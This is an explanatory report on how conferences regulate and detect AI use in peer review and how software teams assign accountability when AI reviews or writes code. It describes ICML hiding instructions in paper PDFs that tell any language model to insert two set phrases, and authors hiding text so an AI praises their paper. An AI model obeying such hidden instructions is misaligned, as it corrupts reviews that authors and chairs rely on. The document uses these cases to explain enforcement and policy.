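American courts mostly let a company choose its own search method, then ask whether the lawyer who signed made a reasonable inquiry. Machine-learning conferences also regulate how reviewers use AI, down to whether they may ask a chatbot to summarise a paper, and their rules differ. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, checked the rules of 63 leading conferences in AI and related fields. Of these, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. The remaining one, AAAI, ran its own AI reviews. Medical journals were stricter, with 28 of 48 prohibiting reviewers from using AI.

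### What the main venues allow

ICML ran two policies side by side in 2026. Policy A banned language models from every stage of reviewing, except where a reviewer used one inadvertently through a search engine or spelling checker. Policy B let reviewers upload the paper to a model that did not train on it and limited how long it kept data. They could ask the model about background and related work and have it polish their text, but could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers, but then had to be willing to follow it as reviewers.

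ICML's sample workflow for Policy B shows what the conference means by polishing. The reviewer reads the paper, asking the model questions as needed, and then, without the model, writes down the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgement with three main reasons, and questions for the authors. The model tidies the prose only after these are written.

In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers not to share submissions with any LLM. For 2026, as part of an experiment, the main track lets reviewers use an LLM, but only one that the conference supplies and only on designated papers. The evaluations and datasets track still bans LLMs and AI agents.

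For its 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose AI use. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses an LLM to write or edit any part of a review to submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and program chairs may consult this material, but authors never see it.

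ACL Rolling Review follows the ethics policy of its parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics. The version that one of the association's conferences used in 2025 let reviewers use LLMs for paraphrasing, grammar and proofreading, but not for a review's content (quoted in Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*).

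| Venue | Permitted uses of AI | May AI expand the reviewer's key points? | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026, Policy A | None | No | Not applicable |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Background, related work, polishing | Probably not | None in the policy |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | The conference's own LLM, on designated papers | Unclear | The conference logs all exchanges |
| ICLR 2027 | Assistance with human writing | Possibly | Original assessment and exchanges with the LLM |
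| ACL Rolling Review | Paraphrasing, grammar, proofreading | No | A question on the review form, with the answer visible to authors |

The answers about expansion are mostly inferred from broader wording. In judgment-grounded expansion, the AI finds the evidence, which is surely part of a review's content. The students' prototype also began by proposing several angles on each claim. This looks a lot like suggesting key points, which Policy B forbids.

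ICLR's rule is harder to apply. It treats a "substantial mismatch" between the reviewer's original assessment and the final review as misrepresentation. A reviewer could report the claim they typed and the comment the AI returned, but chairs comparing the two might disagree about whether the mismatch is substantial. In the invented example about tomato diseases, the AI turned "The evaluation is too narrow" into a complaint about discarded photographs, which one chair might consider a fair elaboration and another a new criticism.

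ICML and ICLR hold reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they used. Under its 2026 rules, ICLR holds both author and reviewer accountable for collusion if the author hides instructions in a paper for an AI to praise it and the reviewer submits the favourable AI review that results. ACL Rolling Review may bar people who submit LLM-generated reviews from submitting papers in the next cycle. NeurIPS may reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers.

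### Confidentiality and judgement

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished submission into a public chatbot may be giving it to a company that stores it or trains on it. ISCA, a computer architecture conference, bans all AI help for this reason in its *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*. Even a draft review can reveal what is in a paper, so letting reviewers use AI only to polish their reviews doesn't remove the risk. Reviewers are also supposed to destroy their copies of a paper afterwards, which is hard to guarantee once one has been pasted into a chatbot.

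A venue can handle much of this by supplying the software, as NeurIPS does. ACL Rolling Review offers a checking tool called REVAS, which runs on a university's own computers and receives only the text of the review. According to *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), the tool comments on qualities such as specificity and does not suggest content. In an early trial on 120 reviews, it flagged 209 comments. The reviews scored higher after reviewers edited them, but REVAS itself did the scoring.

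Venues also want a person to have judged the paper, and protecting confidentiality does not ensure this. A reviewer could keep the paper confidential by running a model on their own laptop, yet have it write the entire review. Another could judge the paper themselves but expose its contents by pasting their draft review into a free chatbot to fix the grammar.

ICML's program chairs made human assessment their top priority, but they also asked which rules reviewers would accept. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of the reviewers who answered strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, they split roughly evenly on whether to allow LLMs. About 70% said they were likely to use LLMs for polishing, and about 40% said that a ban on writing help would hamper them and might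 make them stop reviewing. Only about one in seven people invited to the two surveys replied, so these figures are rough, but they explain why ICML allowed polishing even though its chairs knew this would rule out some methods of detecting violations.

### Can anyone enforce a polishing-only rule?

Saha and colleagues tested this with about 50,000 reviews. They started with 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them. They then had language models review the same papers with varying amounts of human input, and ran detectors on the results. The table gives the share of each kind of review that three of the five detectors classified as AI-generated. The rows with AI involvement come from the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

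| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written from the paper and the venue's guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
| AI-written with general reviewing advice added | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| AI-written from a human's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Human-written and AI-polished | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Entirely human-written | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial products that can also label a review "mixed". The table counts only reviews they labelled "AI", which gives reviewers the benefit of the doubt. Fast-DetectGPT is free and has no "mixed" label.

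To make the reviews from key points, a model extracted the main assessments, about 163 words on average, from a human review. A model then used the paper to expand them to about 679 words. This resembles judgment-grounded expansion, except that no reviewer chose among drafts or checked the evidence. Saha and colleagues think "mixed" best describes these reviews, but Pangram labeled only 5.8% of them that way.

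Even the 3% error rate on polished reviews could lead to many false accusations at a large conference. NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had polished with AI, a 3% error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations, and if a third of them had, it would mean about 750. The error rate also depends on which model the reviewer used. Pangram misclassified 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model.

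To produce these polished reviews, the researchers told the models to preserve the content, withheld the paper, and discarded any result more than 1.25 times the length of the original. Without such precautions, the models sometimes added new criticisms while fixing the grammar, and Pangram classified around 20% of the results as AI-generated. ICML's Policy B lets a reviewer upload the paper to a model and later ask a model to polish the review. A reviewer who does both in the same conversation may end up with criticisms they never made, though ICML does warn reviewers to watch for embellishments.

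Saha and colleagues conclude that venues cannot currently enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing, and that a complete ban is easier to enforce because "mixed" reviews would also count as violations. Even under a ban, the detector Pangram would miss the roughly three-quarters of polished reviews that it labelled "human".

Their conclusion is sound if a venue punishes people based on the detector's output alone. A detector could still help chairs decide which reviews to read first, and ICML's chairs planned not to treat a flag under Policy B as proof of a violation.

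### Wording does not show whose judgement it is

Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show who judged the paper. Suppose one reviewer studies a paper for a day, types six claims and has an AI expand them, while another asks an AI for a verdict and rewrites the answer in their own words. The detector should flag the first review and pass the second, even though only the first reviewer made the main judgements in their review.

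The widely reported figure that 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated came from Pangram's software. Saha and colleagues argue that it probably includes reviews to which people contributed a good deal, since Pangram labels as "AI" over 90% of reviews that AI wrote from a person's key points. The figure is better evidence of how many reviews contained AI prose than of how many reviewers let AI judge the paper.

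### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML enforced Policy A with hidden text rather than wording detectors, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking a particular pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review was very unlikely to contain both by coincidence. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely mentioned finding the hidden text.

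The organisers found and deleted 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Because 51 reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, the organisers also removed them from the pool and deleted all their reviews.

ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, and its heaviest penalty was to reject the submission if that person had broken the rule. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 398 of the 506 reviewers. Some co-authors presumably lost a paper because of a review they knew nothing about.

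The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001, so the individual findings look reliable. The 1% is only a minimum, though, because the method mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the result. Most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could spot and remove it or rewrite the output, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

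The phrases also don't show whose judgement a review contains. A reviewer who uploaded the paper along with their own carefully chosen claims could have received the same two phrases as one who only asked for a review. ICML said it was not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The difference between these reviewers doesn't matter under Policy A, because both broke the rule they had accepted. Under Policy B, reviewers may upload the paper to a model and use it to polish their reviews, so the phrases could appear in a review that broke no rule.

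### Ban it, disclose it, or judge the review

A ban on AI drafting is simple to explain, and extending it to all use of AI protects confidentiality best. A ban also respects authors who want a person to read their work. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to pass a paper to a junior colleague, partly because the colleague could not take part in the later discussion. An AI that drafts a review could not answer for it in that discussion either. But a ban also rules out arrangements like expansion, in which the reviewer at least supplies the verdict, and it would hamper reviewers who find writing difficult. It constrains honest reviewers most, because venues can reliably catch little beyond careless copying.

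The case for disclosure is that reviewers will use AI anyway and a ban teaches them to hide it. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about the ICML case, proposes that reviewers declare one of five levels of use, from grammar correction to delegated judgement. At the fourth level, the AI suggests flaws and the reviewer verifies them, and the essay says venues should expect an audit trail from that level up. QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, for a conference on quantum information, already has reviewers describe the nature and extent of their AI use to the program committee. The weakness of disclosure is that reviewers can under-report. The essay concedes this but expects few to do it because venues can punish dishonesty. That seems optimistic, because the reviewers whom venues can punish are mostly the careless ones.

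A venue could instead ignore the tools and judge only the review. If a review cites a table that doesn't exist, that is an error whether a person or an AI wrote it, and a chair can check it without knowing which. This approach also avoids falsely accusing reviewers of using AI because of their prose style. ICLR follows it in part, because it forbids false or misleading claims whether or not the reviewer used an LLM.

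However, judging reviews well takes expertise and time that chairs often lack. Fichtl and colleagues found that an AI judge could give high overall quality ratings to AI reviews that made generic criticisms and were too generous. Human reviewers gave 50 ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while GPT-5 gave them 6.8 and two open models gave them 7.9. A chair who rewards detail and fluency could easily prefer a review that nobody had thought about. This approach also needs a separate rule for confidentiality, because a reviewer who submits a good review may still have leaked the paper.

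Review quality should probably come first, since a false or empty review harms the authors whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a venue that wants human judgement, as all four of these do, has to ask for some evidence of it.

### Asking for the reviewer's own claims

The easiest useful evidence to collect is a short list of claims that the reviewer writes before using AI. ICLR's original assessment is similar. If the final review criticizes a proof that the list doesn't mention, a chair can ask where the criticism came from. The reviewer may have a good answer, such as having noticed the problem while checking a draft, so the chair should ask before imposing a penalty.

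A reviewer can fake the list of claims by having an AI write the review and then summarising it by hand. ICLR forbids using AI to fill in the original assessment, but cannot reliably detect this. A venue that supplies its own AI tool could make faking harder by keeping the tool locked until the reviewer has submitted the list. The reviewer could still consult another chatbot first, but would gain less from cheating.

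A log of drafts and edits would add evidence of whether reviewers checked the AI's drafts. It could show that a reviewer rejected two drafts and corrected a table number in the third, or accepted six drafts within a minute, but not that they had read the paper. The NeurIPS experiment will record participating reviewers' full exchanges with the conference's LLM, along with their final reviews. Some reviewers will get no LLM, some will get one with minimal guidance, and others will get one with more structured guidance. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. NeurIPS will replace all names with random codes, which suits research but means that nobody can use the logs to question a particular reviewer. A venue that wanted to use logs for accountability would have to keep the names, and would then hold a large store of confidential papers and unguarded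 remarks.

Reading the evidence also takes time. ICLR had 76,139 reviews in 2026. If each had come with a list of claims and a chair had spent two minutes comparing the list with the review, the work would have taken over 2,500 hours. Checking a random 2% would have taken about 50 hours, and chairs could also check any review that authors had challenged. A sample would miss most offenders, but it would give reviewers a reason to keep honest records.

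ICLR requires an original assessment and a transcript from reviewers who disclose using AI, even if they only polished one paragraph, but reviewers who hide it submit nothing extra. ICLR seems to accept that this discourages LLM use, since it invites reviewers to skip the LLM and send their unedited text. A venue that wanted to encourage disclosure could ask every reviewer for a few claims at the start, whether or not they planned to use AI. This would take a few minutes for reviewers who write their own reviews, and chairs could compare the claims with the reviews of those who did not admit to using AI.

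## How software teams assign and record accountability for AI-assisted review

ICLR asks reviewers who use AI to provide their original assessment and their exchanges with the model, so that a chair can question them later. Software teams seldom ask for such records, but their tools automatically record who approved each change and when, so the team knows whom to question after a failure. How carefully that person reviewed the change depends partly on whether they felt accountable for it, and researchers have begun to study how an AI reviewer affects that feeling.

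### Why engineers feel answerable for code

Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025), in *Accountability in Code Review*, studied "felt accountability", a person's sense of having to answer for their work. They interviewed 16 software engineers between October 2023 and January 2024. Because people may flatter themselves in interviews, the researchers also held four online group sessions in February 2024, in which 23 other engineers reviewed code together.

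The interviewees gave four main reasons for caring about the quality of their code. They set themselves standards beyond what the team required, they thought careful work was a matter of integrity, they took pride in it, and they wanted a good reputation. One hoped his code would be good enough for him to keep his job if his employer ever cut a fifth of its developers.

Each group session put the engineers in a different situation, such as junior developers reviewing a senior colleague's code or several teams sharing one codebase. Participants said that a reviewer who approves a change also becomes accountable for it. One said that after approving something, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". They also described setting their pride aside so the group could agree. Alami and colleagues conclude that review turns individual accountability into collective accountability.

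Part of their evidence is that the interviewees tended to say "I" and the groups "we". But these were different people answering different questions, and engineers who have just reviewed code in a group will naturally say "we". They were also freelancers playing assigned roles for $60, and nobody would suffer if the code failed. The sessions are good evidence that engineers believe reviewers are accountable for what they approve, but weaker evidence that this belief makes reviewers more careful, since people who share accountability may leave the checking to each other.

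### When ChatGPT did the reviewing

In the second hour of each session, the researchers showed the group ChatGPT's reviews of the participants' own code, which 18 of the 23 had submitted. Participants generally thought the reviews were good, and one said that ChatGPT had raised security points he might not have considered. But they didn't treat it as a colleague. Another participant said he might ignore its suggestions unless the issue was very big.

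Alami and colleagues give four reasons for this: the AI could not share the blame, there was no human contact, praise from a machine brought no recognition, and participants did not trust the technology. Some of the distrust came from ChatGPT's inability to see the rest of the codebase. Newer tools can fix that, as the assistant at WirelessCar did, but the other three reasons would remain.

Two participants expected AI review to have opposite effects on accountability. One said that with an AI reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible", which might make her check her code more carefully. The other expected "less accountability" because no colleague's opinion would be at stake. The researchers did not follow anyone's later work, so they can't tell which effect would be stronger.

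They also asked about an AI that replaces the human reviewer. If the AI instead comments first and a colleague still has to approve the change, the author knows that a colleague will see the code. One participant suggested using ChatGPT this way, and Alami and colleagues recommend it. This would preserve more of the social pressure on the author, but if the colleague also sees the AI's comments, those comments may anchor the colleague's judgment.

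### Reactions to human and AI feedback

In a companion study, *Human and Machine*, Alami and Ernst (2025) asked 20 engineers to submit code and then review one another's work anonymously. Each engineer received reviews from two or three others. During interviews in September 2024, the researchers also showed them a ChatGPT review of the same code.

The engineers had less need to manage their feelings when reading ChatGPT's feedback because it was polite, but it was sometimes harder to process because it was too detailed and lacked context. They evaluated its suggestions much as they did their peers', but trusted ChatGPT's less. One explained that he at least had a general idea of how much his colleagues knew.

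For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of the 20 engineers again after generating new reviews with a prompt that asked for short, friendly and actionable comments. Most clearly preferred the new reviews, but one noticed that the earlier review had contained more points, and another wanted more detail. The researchers did not count how many real problems each version found, so the more readable reviews may have left out some useful criticism.

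The engineers coped with harsh human feedback by telling themselves that the reviewer meant well, talking it over, becoming defensive, or avoiding the reviewer in future. Avoidance matters for accountability because an author who can choose reviewers may avoid the ones who ask the hardest questions. Authors have less reason to avoid a polite AI, but it also won't think less of them for ignoring a valid criticism, as a colleague might.

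### "Review the AI review"

Between December 2024 and November 2025, Dorner and colleagues asked 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank how they expected code review to change over the next five years. The developers spent a median of about three hours a week on review. 47% expected to be spending more time on it by then, 30% about the same and 23% less.

The survey did not specifically ask about AI, but many developers brought it up. They expected it to handle routine checks while people concentrated on design and on whether the code suited its purpose. Dorner and colleagues quote one who predicted that "we will have to review code and also the AI review of the code". Others thought companies would still need human review for legal reasons. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) likewise reports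 that developers still kept accountability with people, even as agents became more involved in the work.

These are predictions, and Dorner and colleagues don't report how many developers held each view about AI. Still, reviewing the AI's review could change what a reviewer has to answer for. Most colleagues will understand if a reviewer overlooks a bug. But if an AI pointed out the bug and the reviewer dismissed the comment, the team can later ask why. Some reviewers may respond by checking the AI's comments carefully. Others may ask the author to fix everything the AI mentions, because nobody will blame them for being cautious.

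One developer also doubted that AI could both write and review code, because it might not catch its own mistakes. Using another company's model for the review may help, but perhaps only partly. In the study of *Nature* papers, AI reviewers from three companies repeated one another's criticisms much more often than human reviewers did.

### Which AI-written changes get a reviewer's time

When strangers can submit AI-written code with little effort, project maintainers have to decide which submissions deserve a proper review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about this decision. About half of them had reviewed more than 40 pull requests that were largely AI-written.

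The respondents did not reject a change just because AI had written it. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that made sense for the project, and testing beyond the project's automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and own the code after the merge. If these were missing, reviewers were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else, examine it with more suspicion or reject it.

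Rahman and colleagues call missing explanation, testing and ownership "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to make up for what is missing. They treat this debt as separate from correctness, since a correct change can be hard to review if nobody explains its purpose, and an incomplete change can be easy to review if its author states clearly what is unfinished.

The respondents cared more about how a newcomer behaved during the current review than about their online profile. This seems fair, since a first-time contributor can't have a long record with the project but can explain a failed test.

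Some projects have written formal rules on AI use. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

The survey recorded what reviewers said they would do rather than their actual behavior. It received only 261 responses, although the researchers emailed nearly 3,900 addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, so people who felt strongly about AI-written code may be overrepresented.

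Another difficulty is that AI can supply much of the evidence these reviewers want, including sensible explanations, tests and replies to comments, all under a person's account. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that AI makes some signs of effort easier to produce. A promise to maintain the code is harder to fake over months, but the reviewer has to decide before seeing whether the author keeps it.

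### Approvals, sign-off lines, owners and history

Once a team accepts a change, several records can help to establish who was involved.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Which account approved the change, and when | How carefully anyone checked it |
| Signed-off-by line | Who certified that they could legally contribute the code | Whether the code works |
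| Reviewed-by line | Who stated that they had done a technical review | Which parts they examined most closely |
| Named owner | Who is responsible for that part of the codebase | Whether the owner understands its current state |
| Change history | Which account last changed each line | Whether a person or an AI wrote it |

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* gives a simple rule for using these records, which is to hold the developer who presses "Merge" accountable. The advantage is that this identifies one person. But that person may not have reviewed the change, and the engineers in the group sessions thought reviewers were accountable too. GitHub also sells Copilot, an AI tool that writes and reviews code, so it benefits from a rule that puts accountability on its customers' developers.

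According to GitHub's 2025 user documentation, Copilot always left a "comment" review, never "approve" or "request changes". Its reviews therefore did not count towards a project's required approvals and could not block a merge. Vendors often revise such rules, so a team that relies on this one should check that it still applies.

In the Linux kernel project, a developer who submits a patch (a proposed change) adds a Signed-off-by line with their own name, and maintainers who pass the patch on add theirs. By signing, each person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the project's licence. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line because only a person can make the legal certification. The person who submits AI-written code must review it and take responsibility for it.

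A Reviewed-by line records a reviewer's judgment of a patch's quality. Anyone who has done a technical review may offer one, and the patch's author may add it to the next version only with the reviewer's permission. By offering it, the reviewer states that they have raised any concerns with the author, are satisfied with the response, consider the change worthwhile, and know of no problem serious enough to keep it out. A later reader learns much more from this than from a bare "approve", but still has to rely on the reviewer's word.

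### Mapping duties to records

Farrag and Saber examined whether records like these match the duties that AI vendors give their customers. They collected 121 documents, including the instructions for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and 18 sets of terms and policies from seven providers. They divided software work into nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the result, and asked five questions about each.

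The table applies their questions to an invented case in which an engineer called Priya approves an agent's change to a shop's refund page.

| Dimension | Question | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may do this? | Any developer on the payments team |
| Execution | Who did it, and under which identity? | Priya, from her own account |
| Verification | Who must check the work, and does anything force them to? | The vendor's terms make the customer responsible for checking, and the platform requires one approval |
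| Consequence | Do the terms hold the vendor or the customer responsible? | The customer |
| Record | What evidence remains, and for how long? | An approval with Priya's name and the time, which stays with the pull request |

The terms require the customer to evaluate the code, but Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation they collected that would show whether the customer had done so. For example, GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review but not whether they approved the change, which a reader would have to look up in the pull request.

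The gap is wider when an AI gives the approval. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that can evaluate a change itself and approve it if the risk is below a threshold a person has set. Farrag and Saber note that a second vendor has since documented a similar arrangement.

Whether the software forces a check is a separate question from whether a person performs it. A team may truthfully report that every change needs an approval even though an AI approves many of them. At the merge stage, two of the four tools required some action by a person, one could approve low-risk changes itself, and one only advised the user to check.

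If no human reviews a low-risk change, the most sensible person to question about it is whoever set the risk threshold. They are a little like a lawyer who signs off on a document search without reading every document. They can't vouch for each change, but they should be able to explain why they chose that threshold and how often they have checked the changes below it. The team should therefore record who set the threshold and why, and ask them to renew the decision regularly, because otherwise it may outlast their time at the company.

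Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than how teams behave, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. They originally made eight claims that information was missing from the documentation and, to their credit, report that readers who had not made those claims refuted five of them. A page is easy to overlook in a large set of documentation, so their remaining claims about missing records need some caution.

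### What an approval leaves out

Suppose two engineers approve a change to the refund page. Priya tries refunding one item from a discounted order and checks the total by hand. Tom sees that the automated tests have passed and that an AI reviewer has raised no concerns, and approves the change a minute later. The platform records the same decision for both.

Approvals could mean different things before AI as well. One engineer Alami and Ernst interviewed said that he makes fewer suggestions to senior developers. He might mention one or two things and otherwise approve with a thumbs-up. His approval of a senior colleague's change may partly reflect trust in that colleague, which could be reasonable, but anyone who reads the record later may think he inspected the code closely.

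A fuller record doesn't necessarily solve this. Farrag and Saber cite a study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues, who found more defects after release in parts of the software that had received little review participation. McIntosh and colleagues counted approvals without discussion as low participation. Discussion may therefore have been a rough sign of attention, though the study doesn't prove that more of it would have prevented the defects. It becomes a less reliable sign if an AI posts the comments and the author's agent answers them, because a change can then have a long discussion that no person has read.

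Security tools that sign each step of a software process can prove that a step ran and which identity ran it, but not that a person understood the result.

The approval is still useful because it gives the team someone to question. If a customer receives too large a refund, the team can ask both engineers what they expected to happen with a discounted order, though only after the money has been paid. Priya can describe the case she tried, while Tom can say only that the tests passed and the AI flagged no problem.

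A team could ask such questions earlier by choosing a few recent approvals at random each month and asking the reviewers to explain, without consulting an AI, what the change does and what they checked. The team would need some tact, because people forget details and a reviewer who fears humiliation may stop volunteering for difficult reviews. Comparing the reviewers' answers with the faults that later appear would also help, since someone can understand a change well and still miss a bug.

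A less demanding addition would be to ask for one specific sentence with each approval, such as "I refunded one item from a discounted order and the total was correct." If Tom had an AI write that sentence without doing the test himself, he would be making a false claim about his own work, which is much harder to defend than a careless click on "approve".

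## The proposal to end human code review

If many approvals mean as little as Tom's, a team could stop asking people for them. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, June 2026) proposes this for most changes. Coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and fix what fails, would review the code, and people would step in only for exceptions. The paper is an argument with no new data, but some companies have already made part of this change, and their figures help test the proposal.

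### The argument for agent review

Monperrus takes the usual purposes of review (finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team informed) and argues that agents can serve all of them more cheaply than people. A person usually reads only the diff, while an agent can also read the full files, the tests and the history of every function the change touches, then fix a problem and rerun the tests. It can write an explanation of each change for anyone who wants one, and it works the same way at any hour of any day. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and code authors often wait more than a day for useful comments.

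His better argument is against having agents write code that people must review, which is the arrangement most organisations adopt first. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle error, and someone reading a diff will struggle to spot it. Reviewers approve the change because it looks right and the tests pass. Agents also write faster every year while people read at the same speed, so a queue builds up and reviewers hurry. The company then loses much of the speed it wanted from AI, along with the assurance it wanted from human review.

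This argument can work even if agents aren't excellent reviewers, as long as people are poor ones under these conditions. That is plausible, since experienced developers working without AI found only about half of the planted issues in small programs.

The proposal is also more moderate than its title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. People would also handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen or that agents flag as uncertain.

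His evidence that agents review well is weaker. He relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. The share of these problems that AI systems could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But the systems are given a description of each problem, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can notice problems on their own, as a reviewer must. The main studies he cites on AI review itself date from 2022 and 2023, before most coding agents existed.

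### More code than reviewers can read

The claim about pace has much better support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

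The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People only approved it, without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
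| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

If the 89% applies to early 2025, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests at the end of the period as they had then, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Such approvals can follow a careful reading, but increased rubber-stamping would also produce this pattern.

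There was no visible decline in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. As He and colleagues point out, these measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The results still support Monperrus somewhat, because people were reading a smaller share of the code without obvious harm. But code that nobody understands may cause trouble only when someone has to change it, and ten months is a short time for that to happen.

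Meta has faced the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change grew by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%. Together, these imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, but the paper gives no figure for the decline.

The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-authored pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, and that agents alone reviewed 59% of the rest. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-authored pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the figure for human-written ones.

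In 40.1% of the agent-authored pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the only person who looked at the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Independent review is more common for agents' code than for people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less common if they count as the author.

The volume of code may affect review rates more than whether an AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source repositories for AI research, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024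 to below 30%.

### What developers do with agents' comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and AI reviewers, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Some comments included a "suggestion", a proposed edit that the code's author could apply directly.

| | Human reviewers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
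| Suggestions made | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Suggestions adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Statements added per adopted suggestion, on average | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 14,500 adopted suggestions each from agents and people, which supports Monperrus's argument. But agents also made about 73,000 suggestions that developers did not adopt, compared with about 11,000 from people. Agents' comments on human-written code were about seven times as long as people's for the same amount of code. Somebody has to read all this, so agent review takes people's time as well as the money spent running the model.

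A suggestion can also be useful without being adopted. In a sample of 383 suggestions that developers did not adopt, 28.7% were wrong, but in another 24.0% the agent had found a real problem, which the developers fixed in a different way.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* reports that 60% of human comments led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from four AI tools, depending on the tool. These totals include praise and vague advice. Among comments specific enough to act on, about 75% of the human ones led to changes, compared with 1% to 25% of the AI ones. Tools that commented on particular lines did better than those that commented on whole files.

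Both sets of results are getting old. The second study used tools chosen in January 2025, most of which ran on OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Zhong and colleagues collected data up to November 2025. The Code Review Agent Benchmark of March 2026 is somewhat newer and turns human reviewers' comments into tests. *The End of Code Review?* (2026), a blog article on OpenAI's Codex, reports that the agents in that benchmark together handled only about 40% of the tasks. However, agents get no credit for finding problems that the human reviewers missed, and current agents may well do better.

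A larger gap is that these studies include little data on agents reviewing other agents' code, which is what Monperrus proposes. Only 928 of the 278,790 conversations involved an agent reviewing agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work. Even Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review*, which also argues for ending manual review, concedes that a second agent has "the same blind spots" as the first.

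Monperrus's remedy is to require agreement between several independent agents, possibly based on different models. If each of three agents misses a certain kind of fault 30% of the time and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss it about 3% of the time. If they tend to miss the same faults, all three could miss it up to 30% of the time. The true figure is probably in between, since models from different companies overlapped a good deal when they reviewed scientific papers.

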